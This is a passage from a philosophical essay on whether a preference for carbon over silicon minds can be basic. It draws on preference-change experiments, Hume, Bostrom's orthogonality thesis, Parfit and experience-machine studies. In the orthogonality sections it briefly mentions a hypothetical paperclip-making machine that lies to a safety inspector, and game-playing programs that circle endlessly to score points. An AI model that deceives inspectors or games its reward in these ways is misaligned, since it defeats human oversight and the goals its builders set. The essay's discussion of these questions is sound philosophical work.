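To see how much this matters, Chen and Risen had 80 students rank 15 art prints twice. Half chose between their 7th- and 9th-ranked prints before the second ranking, and the rest chose afterwards. In the group that chose first, the chosen and rejected prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places between rankings. In the group that chose afterwards, they moved apart by 1.75 places, which the choice can't have caused because it hadn't happened yet. The difference between the groups wasn't significant. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi later found an error in the theorem that Chen and Risen had published with the experiment. Part of the theorem's result survives, and the experiment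 doesn't depend on it.

Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated Brehm's experiment 10,000 times with imaginary people whose tastes never changed, and the spread between ratings of chosen and rejected items still appeared. It was also larger for difficult choices than for easy ones, a pattern psychologists had taken as a sign of dissonance.

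Researchers have since found ways to separate the two explanations. Tali Sharot and colleagues asked people to choose between pairs of holiday destinations that supposedly flashed up too fast to read. The screen actually showed nonsense strings of letters for two thousandths of a second, so the choices couldn't reveal anyone's taste in holidays. People still raised their ratings of the places they thought they had picked, but not of places a computer had picked for them. When Izuma and Murayama combined four studies that dealt with the flaw, the average effect was 0.26, compared with 0.61 in an earlier meta-analysis of ordinary studies. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (2021), Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman combined 43 such studies, covering 2,191 people. They found an average effect of 0.40 and no sign that journals had published only the studies that found an effect.

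*Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) provides the strongest contrary evidence, from an experiment with lotteries that paid real money. Participants first chose between each of eight target lotteries and an alternative. The alternatives were all obviously worse for some participants, to lead them to choose the targets, and all obviously better for the rest, to lead them to reject the targets. Everyone then chose between each target and a new lottery. If choosing something makes people like it, participants who had first chosen the targets should have picked them more often in this second round. Among the 586 people who made the expected first choices, those who had chosen the targets picked them 6.05 times out of eight on average, compared with 6.02 for those who had rejected them. *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* also reports an experiment with no effect.

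The lottery result is convincing, but the participants had nothing to regret, because they had taken the obviously better bet. Alós-Ferrer and Granic say they weren't testing choices with trade-offs, which are the ones that should produce dissonance. Almost any decision about uploading involves many trade-offs. On balance, difficult choices seem likely to change preferences a little.

It's much less clear how long the change lasts. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes one early study in which the effect on ratings of books held steady for half an hour, and another in which the effect on ratings of jobs was gone after 90 minutes. Both studies were done before anyone had spotted the flaw. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* covers a later experiment in which people still rated holiday destinations higher three years after choosing them. Izuma and Murayama aren't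 persuaded, because the comparison choices were made three years after the original ones, and the researchers didn't report a significant difference between the two at the three-year mark.

An effect of this size might matter to someone who is nearly undecided about uploading. Suppose a man rates uploading at 50 and staying in his body at 51. If he tells a dinner party that he would never upload, he may leave slightly surer of it. If he had leaned towards uploading by a point and put down a deposit, he might have grown keener on it instead. Nothing in these experiments suggests that a single choice could close a gap like Beth's.

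### Sour grapes and planned tastes

In all these experiments, the researchers arranged the influence and the participants mostly didn't know about it, so the participants weren't controlling their preferences. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster distinguishes between people whose desires adjust to their circumstances without their noticing and people who set out to change what they want.

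The title of Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* comes from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls a preference "adaptive" when a person has it because the alternative is out of reach, and formed it through a process they aren't aware of. Wanting the alternative less relieves the frustration of not having it. In what he calls character planning, by contrast, a person sees that they can't have something, or that they would be better off with different desires, and deliberately cultivates different desires. A man who has to give up running after an injury might work at learning to love swimming. Elster thinks an observer can often tell the two apart, because people who adapt tend to devalue what they can't have, while people who plan tend to find more to like in what they can have.

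Sour grapes could bias both sides of the uploading dispute. Nobody can upload yet, and everyone expects to die, so people have a strong motive to decide that a longer life in a computer would be cold and pointless. Uploads who could never return to a body would have just as strong a motive to decide that bodies were overrated. Elster also describes people who want things because they are out of reach, and some of the present enthusiasm for uploading might fade if it became available.

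One way to check whether a preference is adaptive, meaning shaped by the options available, is to ask what would happen if those options changed. Suppose a woman has always been keen on uploading her mind, until a doctor tells her that a brain condition makes her unsuitable. Within a month she is saying that life in silicon could never be real. If the doctor then finds that he mixed up the scans, and she becomes keen again, her objection to silicon was probably adaptive. If she still objects, she may have discovered something during that month that matters to her.

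An adaptive preference is still a preference, though. For that month the woman may have ranked her body above silicon in what she felt and judged as well as said. She would be wrong about herself only if she thought her condition hadn't influenced that ranking. Elster objects that she didn't shape the preference herself, so satisfying it counts for less.

### Do people have a say in what they value?

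The exchange that opened the dispute was partly about whether people may define "I" as they please in their values. A very similar argument has arisen over cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival. In Econlib's *I don't want to achieve immortality through my work*, a sceptic recalls asking the economist Robin Hanson why he didn't simply define himself as something more durable, such as his Y-chromosome, his writings or carbon. Hanson replied that there are limits to what people can choose to identify with. The sceptic then asks why not try to overcome those limits with psychiatric drugs or brain surgery.

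The sceptic means this as a taunt, but both of them could be right. Hanson can't identify with carbon just by announcing that he does, any more than Beth can earn the billionaire's money just by announcing that she prefers uploading. But something else might lead him to identify with carbon.

Bensinger denied that people alive today have "full and complete control" over their preferences. The toxin puzzle supports the stronger claim that they have almost no direct control over them, at least when they see good reasons on the other side. The commenter who answered him thought it was bad to believe that you have no choice about how you value experience. If "choice" means adopting a value the way one adopts a definition, the commenter is wrong. But people do choose what they read, whom they live with and which habits they practise, and these choices affect what they come to want.

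Beth could use this. She could visit her husband on his screen every evening, get to know other uploads, and stop watching films in which they go mad. She would be deliberately using exposure and association on herself, as the experimenters did on their subjects, but for years instead of minutes. No study described here has tested whether that works for a preference as deep as hers, and it might backfire. She could end up putting uploading at 65, or find the screen so unlike her husband that she puts it at 20.

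She would also be using one preference to change another. She wants to want uploading because she loves her husband, and she didn't choose to love him either. Her sister, who is glad she prefers flesh, could use the same methods to keep that preference, by avoiding uploads and spending more time in the garden. People have the most control over a preference when they are close to undecided, since a deliberate choice may then be enough to settle it.

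## Could a mind have any values, and what would that show about human beings?

Beth's sister is glad that she prefers flesh to silicon. If her relatives keep arguing with her, she might say there is nothing to argue about, because a mind can value anything and so hers can value carbon. Bensinger granted the first claim, at least for carbon. Philosophers have argued about whether a mind can value anything, in one form or another, for nearly three hundred years. The inference from what possible minds can value to what the sister can value gets less attention, and it is the weaker part of her argument.

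### Hume's finger

In 1739 David Hume wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger. In *Rationality and Time* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit quotes Hume as saying that it is no more contrary to reason to prefer "my own acknowledged lesser good" to a greater one.

Hume thought that reasoning deals with what is true or false, and that a desire is neither. Parfit (1984) explains in *Reasons and Persons* that Hume would call a desire unreasonable only if it rested on a mistaken belief. If a man has his facts right and simply minds a scratch more than the end of the world, Hume thinks reasoning has nothing to correct, though he isn't recommending that preference or its opposite.

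The argument that a mind could have any values usually goes something like this:

1. Intelligence is skill at forming accurate beliefs and at working out how to get what one wants.
2. Beliefs can't produce a basic desire by themselves.
3. So a mind could become as intelligent as you like without acquiring any particular basic desire.
4. For any consistent set of basic desires, some possible mind could have it to begin with.
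5. So any level of intelligence can go with any consistent set of basic desires.

The first premise is a choice of definition, and people who think real intelligence includes judging what is worth wanting won't accept it. The second is Hume's theory of motivation, which implies that believing it's raining won't make a man pick up his umbrella unless he also wants to stay dry. The fourth is easy to overlook, but the argument needs it because even if no belief can force a mind to want one thing rather than another, something else, such as the nature of desire itself, might prevent minds from wanting certain things.

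### The space of possible minds

Yudkowsky supports the fourth premise by pointing out how many possible minds there are. In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, he imagines a map of them on which all human beings fit into a tiny dot. He then considers only the minds whose designs can be written in a trillion ones and zeros or fewer, which leaves roughly 2 to the power of a trillion designs. Any one of these could disprove a claim that all minds do something, or prove a claim that at least one mind does. He concludes that for almost any logically consistent property you can imagine, some possible mind has it.

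A huge number of possible minds doesn't guarantee that one of them has a given property. There are infinitely many whole numbers, but none is both odd and even. The number of possible minds supports the argument only if nothing rules the property out, which is presumably why Yudkowsky says "logically consistent". Someone who thinks no mind could hate silicon for its own sake will say that this property isn't consistent.

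Yudkowsky's *No Universally Compelling Arguments* offers a more direct reason. A mind is a physical system. If one system agrees after hearing an argument, an engineer could in principle build another that hears the same argument and doesn't agree. Yudkowsky imagines a mind in which a certain transistor goes to +3 volts when it accepts an argument. We could build a near copy with a little grey man under a trapdoor, who climbs out at that moment and sets the transistor to −3 volts. An argument that persuaded every possible mind would have to stop him from doing this. Yudkowsky thinks that whether an argument is compelling depends on the mind that processes it.

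But a critic could say that the rest of this mind has accepted the argument and the grey man only keeps it from saying so. To show that a mind could be unmoved, we need one that differs throughout, in what it plans, seeks and avoids, and not just at one transistor. It's hard to see why the mind that agrees would be physically possible but this one wouldn't, so I think Yudkowsky is right about the general point. The grey man is still useful because he shows how a mind could deny a value it has.

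### The orthogonality thesis

The best-known statement of the view is *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). The philosopher Nick Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes of a graph, with a possible agent at more or less every point. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. One of these agents might be far cleverer than any human being and want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

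He says "more or less" because there are exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory to hold a very complicated goal. A goal also has to connect with how the agent makes decisions, or it wouldn't be the agent's goal, and that connection takes some processing power. An intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The last exception resembles a case in the dispute about carbon. A silicon mind that wanted there to be no silicon minds, and could switch itself off, might not last long either, but it could exist. Bostrom notes that an upload might inherit the motives of the person whose brain it came from, though the process could also corrupt them. If technicians scanned Beth's sister against her will, they might well create a silicon mind that prefers carbon.

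Bostrom adds in a footnote that his claim is about what is logically possible, and that giving a powerful agent a chosen goal may be very hard in practice. A commenter on *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* calls the thesis obviously true in principle but obviously false in practice, since people will find some pairings of intelligence and goal much easier to build than others. Only the claim about what is possible in principle matters for the sister, because nobody needs to build her.

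Hume's theory of motivation would support the thesis, but Bostrom doesn't think he needs it. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, such as the belief that cruelty is wrong, an agent might have another desire strong enough to outweigh that motive, or it might be extremely intelligent and never form the belief. Bostrom also suggests that engineers might build a system so alien that it pursues a goal without having anything like beliefs or desires. This reply is harder to assess because it isn't clear what having a goal would mean in such a system, but either of the first two would be enough.

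### The man who doesn't mind Tuesdays

Parfit thought, against Hume, that some desires are irrational in themselves. He imagines a man who cares a great deal about his future pleasures and pains, except those that fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows which will hurt more, that he will be the one who suffers, and that Tuesday is only a name in a calendar. When Tuesday arrives, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

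Parfit says of the fact that the agony will be on a Tuesday, "This is no reason." He similarly criticizes another imaginary man, who cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about everything later. Offered two weeks of pain in eleven months or three weeks in thirteen months, this man counts the three weeks as 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 weeks and chooses them.

Parfit mainly criticizes preferences that draw an arbitrary line between equally bad pains or equally good pleasures. He thinks other odd desires can be free of irrationality. For example, some people love cold showers and others hate them, and many can't stand the squeak of chalk but don't mind very similar squeaks. He considers none of these people irrational.

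If Parfit is right, some preferences are mistakes even though they don't rest on any false belief. That doesn't show that a mind couldn't have them. His example is a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays, and Parfit can hardly call this man irrational unless such a man is possible. Bostrom replies in much the same way, pointing out that someone with this indifference could be an excellent planner, able to get all his operations scheduled for a Tuesday.

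The philosopher Sharon Street doubts that the man is clearly irrational once we fill in the details. According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post by Richard Chappell, she distinguishes two versions of him. In one, his preferences change at midnight, so he books the operation on Monday and tries to escape from the hospital on Tuesday. This version seems closest to what Parfit wrote, but Street thinks that such a man's earlier and later selves are effectively at war, almost as if a different person took over the body once a week.

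In the other version, a man called Indy doesn't mind pain on Tuesdays, even while he is feeling it. Because of some strange evolutionary history, he goes through a regular cycle, and on certain days, which happen to be Tuesdays, he is as detached from pain as a Buddhist monk sitting on hot coals. It seems perfectly sensible for Indy to book his operation for a Tuesday, when the pain won't bother him.

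Chappell replies that this is no longer a preference about Tuesdays. He offers Indy a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. The machine that produces the suffering can also make Indy believe it's another day, so his detachment doesn't protect him. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all. If he chooses Tuesday, he looks as irrational as Parfit's man.

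This is a convincing reply to the defence of Indy, and it also shows how someone can be wrong about what their preference is for. Indy might have told people for years that he doesn't care what happens to him on Tuesdays. But Chappell points out that if someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he would notice one day that he had stopped minding pain and infer that it must be Tuesday. The detachment comes first and has nothing to do with the name of the day, so Indy doesn't care about Tuesdays as such, though a mind that did is possible.

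### Does a want have to make sense?

According to an old view in philosophy, nobody can want something without seeing something good about it. If this is true, it may be impossible to prefer carbon minds to silicon ones without seeing something good about carbon.

The view allows for many strange desires. Parfit quotes Thomas Nagel's example of someone who wants there to be parsley on the moon, and tries to smuggle some onto a rocket, because he likes the idea. Parfit calls this an excellent whim. He also mentions a story about lovers who jump off a cliff at the height of their ecstasy, which seems less mad once we know that they want their lives to end at the best moment. The urge to jump that many people feel at the edge of a precipice is a harder case. Some want to soar through the air, which is at least an attractive idea. Others have no wish to soar or to die, and it isn't obvious that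 they see anything good about jumping.

Even if those people are mistaken about their urge, the view limits how a mind must think of what it wants much more than what it can want. Someone who hates silicon might think that living tissue is beautiful, or that minds should be made of the material they started in. She would then see something good in carbon. A defender of the view could add that she has to be right about what is good, but that further claim is much harder to defend.

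Another objection starts from how we decide that a creature has desires. We can't observe desires directly, so we look for a combination of beliefs and desires that makes sense of what the creature does, an approach best known from the work of Donald Davidson. On a strong version of this approach, if we could make no sense of a creature's supposed desires, we would have no grounds for saying it had any, and we might as well explain its movements by physical causes alone, as we do the weather.

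In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, Yudkowsky complains about people who say that anything that doesn't think their way is "by definition" not a mind. He is right that a definition settles very little, since a machine we refuse to call a mind may still turn the furniture into paperclips. But their objection is also about evidence, and it seems to rule out some supposed minds, such as one whose wants changed completely every second and never affected what it did.

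We could interpret a mind that had one peculiar want and the ordinary skill to pursue it. A machine that buys wire, builds factories and lies to the safety inspector is easy to interpret as wanting paperclips. Someone who turns down every offer of a silicon body, at any price, but otherwise lives like her neighbours is even easier to interpret.

### Would enough understanding change what a mind wants?

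Moral realists believe that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks of them. Some of them expect a sufficiently intelligent mind to discover these facts and act on them. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* argues that a mind able to take over the world would have to know calculus, and that a mind able to discover abstract mathematical facts could discover moral facts too. It also argues that being able to imagine a brilliant paperclip maker doesn't show that one is possible, since people can also imagine a mathematician announcing the largest prime number, although there isn't one.

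Knowing what is right is different from caring about it, so the objection needs a link between them. *The domain of orthogonality* assumes that moral truths are self-motivating, and concludes that a large part of Bostrom's graph would then be empty. The mathematician Olle Häggström set out a similar argument in 2018. If there are moral facts, a superintelligence could know them, and nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without being moved to do it, then a superintelligence would be moved to do what is right.

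Dung takes this seriously in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, partly because many experts hold the views it depends on. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of those who specialise in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards the view that moral judgements motivate, while 45% favoured the opposite view. Dung expects realists to be more likely than others to deny that moral judgements must motivate, so fewer may hold both views than these figures suggest.

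He replies that the denial is about what counts as a moral judgement, not about how someone could behave. A professor might write excellent papers on ethics, give her friends wise advice, and never once feel moved to do what she says is right. Philosophers who think that moral judgements must motivate usually accept that someone could behave like this. They say that she isn't really making moral judgements, and perhaps is only using "right" to mean what other people call right. They would have to say the same of a superintelligence that said killing was wrong and then turned everybody into paperclips, and Dung writes that this "is not comforting."

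A realist could answer that a mind that can't make genuine moral judgements is missing some knowledge, so it isn't supremely intelligent. That may be right, but it uses "intelligence" to mean more than skill at prediction and planning. Bostrom already allows that his agent might lack whatever faculty is needed to fully understand morality. The two sides can agree about which minds are possible and still disagree about which to call intelligent.

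Müller and Michael Cannon raise a related objection. People can ask whether their goals are worth pursuing, so a machine that surpasses people at every kind of thinking should be able to ask this too. Dung agrees, but thinks the machine might not want to change its goal as a result. In a summary of his article, he compares the machine to someone who wants his football team to win. If he lost that goal, he might join the other side, which would be bad for his team.

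This is less convincing about human beings, who often give up religions, careers and political causes that they once valued for their own sake. Dung suggests that our truly final goals may be biological drives, like the desire for food, but this seems too narrow. His better suggestion is that people and machines may differ, so that intelligence and final goals vary freely in artificial minds "but not in humans".

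Understanding might not change people's attitudes either. In *An Interview with Derek Parfit*, Parfit (1995) considers our tendency to care more about future pain than past pain. He describes the pessimistic possibility that we could see that such an attitude is irrational and still be "lumbered" with it.

Even if understanding a moral truth always motivated a mind to act on it, minds could still have many different preferences about carbon. A realist might expect every fully informed mind to give up the wish to destroy all silicon minds. But just as it's hard to think of a moral truth that forbids cold showers, it's hard to think of one that forbids Beth's sister from keeping her own body.

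### Evolved minds and built ones

Recent writers on AI still rely on the orthogonality thesis, often in a cautious form. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes it to mean that being good at finding means to ends doesn't guarantee having any particular final goal, such as human welfare. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, use it to question the assumption that machines become more moral as they become more intelligent.

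*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the thesis that a mind could have any values, and calls stories about paperclip makers highly unrealistic. It argues that intelligence comes with values built in, because perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive and flourish. What an organism learns therefore depends on what it needs. A squirrel, for example, has a good memory for buried nuts because it lives on them.

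This is a reasonable account of squirrels and people. It counts against the orthogonality thesis only if every possible mind must get its intelligence in a similar way. Dung points to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to do whatever earns it the most reward. Engineers can choose more or less any reward, and the program may become very good at earning it. Some programs that play video games have learned to go round in circles indefinitely because this scores points. But Dung admits that nobody has shown that just any reward could produce a mind with a superintelligence's full range of abilities, and the evolutionary argument may have some force here.

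*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) defends the thesis by separating intelligence from wisdom. Intelligence means accepting a goal and pursuing it well, while wisdom includes asking whether the goal is worth pursuing. The distinction is useful, but it won't persuade anyone who disagrees, because defining intelligence as working within a given goal already assumes that intelligence doesn't supply the goal.

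### From possible minds to actual people

Overall, it seems likely that a mind could have more or less any consistent set of values, including a strict preference for carbon that doesn't depend on any belief about what silicon minds are like. So Beth's sister is right about that much. The trouble is that three different claims sound alike:

- For every set of values, there is a possible mind that has it.
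- Every mind can adopt every set of values.
- Whatever a mind says it values, it values.

A small example shows that the first can be true while the others are false. Suppose there are only two sets of values, preferring carbon and preferring silicon, and only two possible minds, Moss and Flint. Moss prefers carbon, Flint prefers silicon, and neither can change its preference. A grey man in Flint's loudspeaker makes Flint announce that it prefers carbon. Every set of values then has a mind that holds it, but Flint can't adopt Moss's values, and what Flint says about its own is false.

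In logical notation, with H(*m*, *v*) for "mind *m* has values *v*", the first claim is

∀*v* ∃*m* H(*m*, *v*),

which reads "for every *v* there is some *m* that has it". We may pick a different mind for each set of values. The claim that every mind can adopt every set begins ∀*m* ∀*v* instead, so it has to hold for whichever mind we are given, and it is about what that mind could come to have. The claim about what minds say brings in speech, which doesn't appear in the formula at all.

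Even if a mind could have any values, it wouldn't follow that people can choose their own values or that they are always right about what they value. Similarly, any height between five and six feet is the height of some possible adult, but nobody concludes that a man of five foot four can choose to be six foot, or that he must be right if he says he is five foot eight. People make this kind of inference more easily about values, perhaps because they have some influence over what they come to want and are often right about it. The existence of strange possible minds doesn't explain or support either of those facts about human beings.

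The fact that a mind is possible also doesn't make it probable that any particular person is like it. Yudkowsky's argument for strange minds depends on there being an enormous number of possible designs, nearly all of them outside the small region that contains human minds. One of those designs enjoys having its teeth drilled, but that gives a dentist no reason to expect a patient to enjoy it. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky allows that some arguments might persuade any human being with an intact brain, even though no argument would persuade every possible mind. If there were an argument like that for uploading, it would change Beth's sister's mind but not a true silicon-hater's.

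If her brother says that nobody could want to be made of carbon for its own sake, or that the idea makes no sense, she can reply that the idea does make sense and that some mind could want exactly that. He can still say that she doesn't. The same applies to an enthusiast who claims to want a digital life for its own sake. A mind with that preference is possible too, but he may or may not have one.

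As with Ann, her relatives would need evidence about her in particular. Indy's friends could have found out what he really minded by separating the day from the detachment that normally came with it. Her relatives could likewise try to separate carbon from everything she associates with it.

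## Can a preference for carbon be basic, or does it rest on beliefs?

Beth's sister may mean any of several things when she says that she wants to stay carbon. Before her relatives can separate carbon from what she associates with it, they need some idea of what that might be:

- She doubts that a silicon mind would be conscious.
- She thinks it would be conscious but wouldn't be her.
- She distrusts whoever would own the computer.
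- The idea disgusts her.
- She is attached to the body she has.
- None of these. She just wants minds to be made of living tissue.

If her refusal rests on doubts about consciousness, survival or the owner, it is a derived preference, because she could lose it by changing her mind about a fact. Disgust is harder to classify, because feeling sick is not a belief that could be false. But if she refuses only to avoid that feeling, a treatment that removed it would suit her just as well, as the pill would have suited Issa. Attachment to her own body isn't really a preference for carbon, because it would also make her refuse a move into a younger, healthier living body, and it gives her no reason to mind what a stranger is made of.

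### Taking the reasons away

Her relatives could ask her to suppose that each of her reasons no longer applied, and see whether she still refuses. Say she values staying in her body at 60. They ask what uploading would be worth to her as they keep adding promises to the offer.

| Offer | Value to her |
|---|---|
| Uploading as she now imagines it | 5 |
| The upload would certainly be conscious | 20 |
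| It would certainly be her | 40 |
| She would own the computer, and nobody else could switch it off | 52 |
| She would feel no disgust | 55 |

She first rated uploading 55 points below keeping her body, and the gap is now 5. Only those 5 points could be a basic preference for carbon, and even they might be attachment to her own body. Her relatives could check by offering her a new living body on the same terms. If she rates it at 55, the same as uploading, she is attached to the body she has. If she rates it at 60, the same as keeping her body, she seems to mind the silicon.

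The size of each step depends on the order of the promises. If her relatives had first promised that she would own the computer, her figure would hardly have moved, because a mindless machine doesn't need protecting from its owner. The final figure should be the same in any order.

A person may also have two reasons that are each enough alone. Someone who thinks that the scan kills people and that crooks run the company will still refuse after her friends talk her out of one of these beliefs. A more charitable explanation of why Ann might give a new reason each time she refuses is that she may have had several all along. If so, her friends should ask her to imagine a case where none of them applies.

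### When people don't accept the terms

The best-studied test of this kind is the "experience machine", which the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined in 1974. It could give people any experiences they liked, such as writing a great poem or being loved, while they believed it was all real. In a later version, trustworthy aliens provide machines for everyone, so nobody has to stay behind to look after others. If people still refuse, it seems they must care about something besides how their lives feel from the inside. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 84% refused in one study and 71% in another.

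But many of them hadn't accepted the terms of the story. In the first study, 34% of those who refused had disregarded part of it, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. In a later study by Löhr, 39% of the ordinary people who refused, and 46% of the philosophers, had disregarded part of the story or imagined features that nobody had mentioned. One philosopher's reason was that his girlfriend would be sad. Similarly, someone who says she would refuse to upload "even if it definitely worked" may still be picturing a procedure that might fail. Her preference would then look basic but rest on a doubt about the procedure.

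Researchers can make the opposite mistake. The first study counted people who found the machine "scary or unnatural" as having overactive imaginations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this unfair, because the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing it. If Beth's sister says that a silicon mind would be unnatural, she might be misunderstanding the offer, or she might be stating her actual objection to it.

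Feelings don't always change when a person accepts a stipulation, either. In 1986 Paul Rozin and his colleagues found that people were reluctant to eat fudge shaped like dog faeces, although they knew it was fudge. The sister could likewise be convinced that an upload would be conscious, safe and herself, and still shudder. If she is told to imagine that she doesn't shudder, she has to predict how she would choose without a feeling she has now, and she could get that wrong too.

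The thought experiment can also assume too much. If her relatives tell her to suppose that uploading would be just as good for her in every way, they rule out her preference along with her reasons for it.

So if a preference remains after the test, that is some evidence that it is basic, but not proof. The evidence is stronger if she can correctly explain the offer back to her relatives, and if her answers change when they change something that should matter to her.

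### Gasoline Gal

In *Gasoline Gal looks under the hood (post 1 of 3)*, a short story on LessWrong, a woman called Galaxy test-drives a used Chevrolet and finds it suspiciously quiet. The owner has replaced the engine with a hydrogen fuel cell, and the car accelerates at least as well as before. It already has a speaker that warns pedestrians, and he offers to make the speaker sound like an ordinary engine and to add vibrating parts, until she can't tell the difference from the driver's seat.

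She turns him down. She grew up working on engines in her father's repair shop, where people called her Gasoline Gal, and she wants something literally exploding under the hood. The owner suggests she might come to love fuel cells if she worked with them. She says that may be true, but she isn't looking to reform her motives. He then asks whether internal combustion is really a terminal value for her. "Heck if I know!" she answers. The next day she buys an ordinary car that costs a little more and accelerates a little more slowly.

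Gal is sure that she doesn't want the fuel cell but has no idea whether that preference is basic. This seems sensible, because people know what they want better than they know why they want it.

In *The language of desire (post 2 of 3)*, torekp (2015), who wrote the story, defends her with a theory about what desires refer to. For a desire and a belief to combine and produce an action, they have to be about the same thing. On this theory, what a desire is about depends on what caused it. For example, Allie gets gifts and love letters from a secret admirer and longs to meet him. She doesn't know that the admirer is Bob, but her desire is for Bob because he sent the letters that caused it.

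The other part of the defence is that people come to value things for their own sake after first valuing them for what they led to. Parents can praise a child for sharing toys and later stop, because the child has started to enjoy being generous. A desire may form around something early in life and stay fixed on it permanently. Gal's desire formed around real engines, so she wants a real engine and not a perfect imitation, even if she could never detect the difference.

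This is a good explanation of how Gal could have such a preference, but it doesn't show that she does. Her childhood included engines, her father, the smell of petrol, and the pleasure of being good at something, and she might have come to love any of these. One commenter thought she wanted to belong to a gasoline culture more than she wanted gasoline. Allie's letters have more than one cause too. If Bob typed them, his typewriter helped to produce her feelings, but she doesn't want to meet it. torekp grants that if several pranksters had sent the letters, it would be unclear whom Allie wanted.

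Carbon is like the typewriter here. Everyone Beth's sister has ever loved was made of living tissue, but they were also conscious and warm, and tended to laugh at her jokes. Her desire for human company developed in response to all of these traits together, and nothing in her life so far has separated them.

Gal also says that the materials don't matter to her. She cares about the process inside the engine. Someone who felt the same way about minds would reject a machine that only behaved like a person, but might accept a silicon brain that worked as a living one does, neuron by neuron. The story therefore supports caring about how a mind works internally, but defending the sister also requires the claim that what the mind is made of matters.

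Another commenter on the story imagined that Gal would die without the fuel cell and still refused it. The commenter thought she would probably be misjudging her own preferences and would come to regret her refusal, but if not, she would be very odd rather than irrational. This is closer to the choice a dying person might face over uploading. But it tests how strong a preference is, not whether it is basic. Most people would give up their grandmother's ring to save their lives, even if they loved it for its own sake.

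### Husbands, watches and old erasers

Commenters on the story also offered cases that don't involve engines. In one, Gal wants her husband to be faithful, but he has an affair that she never discovers. He catches no disease and treats her exactly as before. It would be strange to tell her that she had only ever wanted to believe he was faithful. One commenter said he wouldn't mind such an affair, but he described himself as unusual and had little experience of jealousy.

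The preference for a faithful husband easily passes the stipulation test, because most people still mind infidelity when they imagine it without the disease, the lies and the heartbreak. So it is not confused to want something whose absence one would never notice. But infidelity also breaks a promise, which a husband whose neurons turn out to be silicon may never have done.

In another example, someone has two identical watches, one of which was a present from his grandfather. He would hate to lose that one but wouldn't much mind losing the other. A commenter called this "essentialist thinking", arguing that the watches differ only by a mental tag in the owner's picture of the world. That seems wrong, because his grandfather wore only one of them, and that is a fact about the watches.

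The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended attachments of this kind in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011). He thought that people who value something have a reason to keep that very thing, even if they could replace it with something slightly better. The reason may be the thing's own merit, as with a fine old building, or the person's history with it. Cohen had used the same eraser since he was a young lecturer, and he didn't want a better one. He didn't think such reasons always outweigh others, and a beautiful building may have to come down if it is dangerous.

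If Cohen is right, Beth's sister can reasonably want to keep her body even if an upload would be slightly better, and she can want this without any false belief. She might feel the same about humanity. But Cohen's reasons apply to any valuable thing that already exists, whatever it is made of. The man with the watch doesn't think steel is better than brass, and he would treasure a brass watch if his grandfather had owned one. If human beings had always been made of silicon, someone who thought like Cohen would have wanted them to stay that way.

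### Would she want carbon if she were already silicon?

We can test for this by reversing the question, as the philosopher Felipe De Brigard did in a version of Nozick's story published in 2010. As The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man comes to your door and explains that there has been a mix-up and your whole life so far has taken place inside an experience machine. He asks whether you would like to be unplugged.

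De Brigard asked students to imagine that they were already living in Nozick's experience machine and could leave. Of those told nothing about their real lives, 54% chose to leave, compared with 50% of those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco and 13% of those told they were really in a maximum-security prison. He concluded that people who refuse to enter the machine mostly don't want to abandon the life they know, whether or not it is real.

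The study was small, with only 24 students per version, so the first two results differ by one person. The prison result mostly reflects a dislike of prison. Weijers (2013) points out in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* that De Brigard didn't try Nozick's original story on any of his students, so we can't measure how much the reversal changed people's answers. Still, if people cared about reality as much as the original results suggest, far more than half should have left for Monaco.

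Weijers ran a more careful series of tests. About 16% of his students would connect to Nozick's machine. Removing distractions from the story raised that share by 16 percentage points. Asking what a stranger should do raised it by another 12, and adding that the stranger had already spent half his life in the machine raised it by 12 more. By then a small majority chose the machine.

Basil Smith objected in 2011 that leaving the machine means losing everyone you have ever known, which is another explanation for De Brigard's results. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018) tested this by asking 140 American adults whether connecting would be the best thing for them, and 58% said no. In the scenario given to another 101 people, all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, so they had lost them either way. Only 32% of this group said no. Much of what had looked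 like a preference for reality was apparently a preference for being with the same people.

This suggests another line for the sister's table. Nearly everyone she loves is carbon, so staying carbon means staying with them. She might feel differently if her parents, children and friends had all followed Beth's husband into the computer. If she still refused, that would rule out one of the more likely explanations of her refusal, which is that she wants to stay with the people she loves.

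Bostrom and Ord (2006) proposed the general method of reversing the question in *The Reversal Test*, to expose status quo bias, an inappropriate preference for leaving things as they are. When someone says that raising some quantity would be bad, they ask whether lowering it would be good. Anyone who says that would be bad too needs to explain why the quantity is already at its best level. *Reversal test*, a LessWrong page, applies the method to people who oppose longer lives. They should either want lives to be shorter or have a strong reason to think that the present length is ideal.

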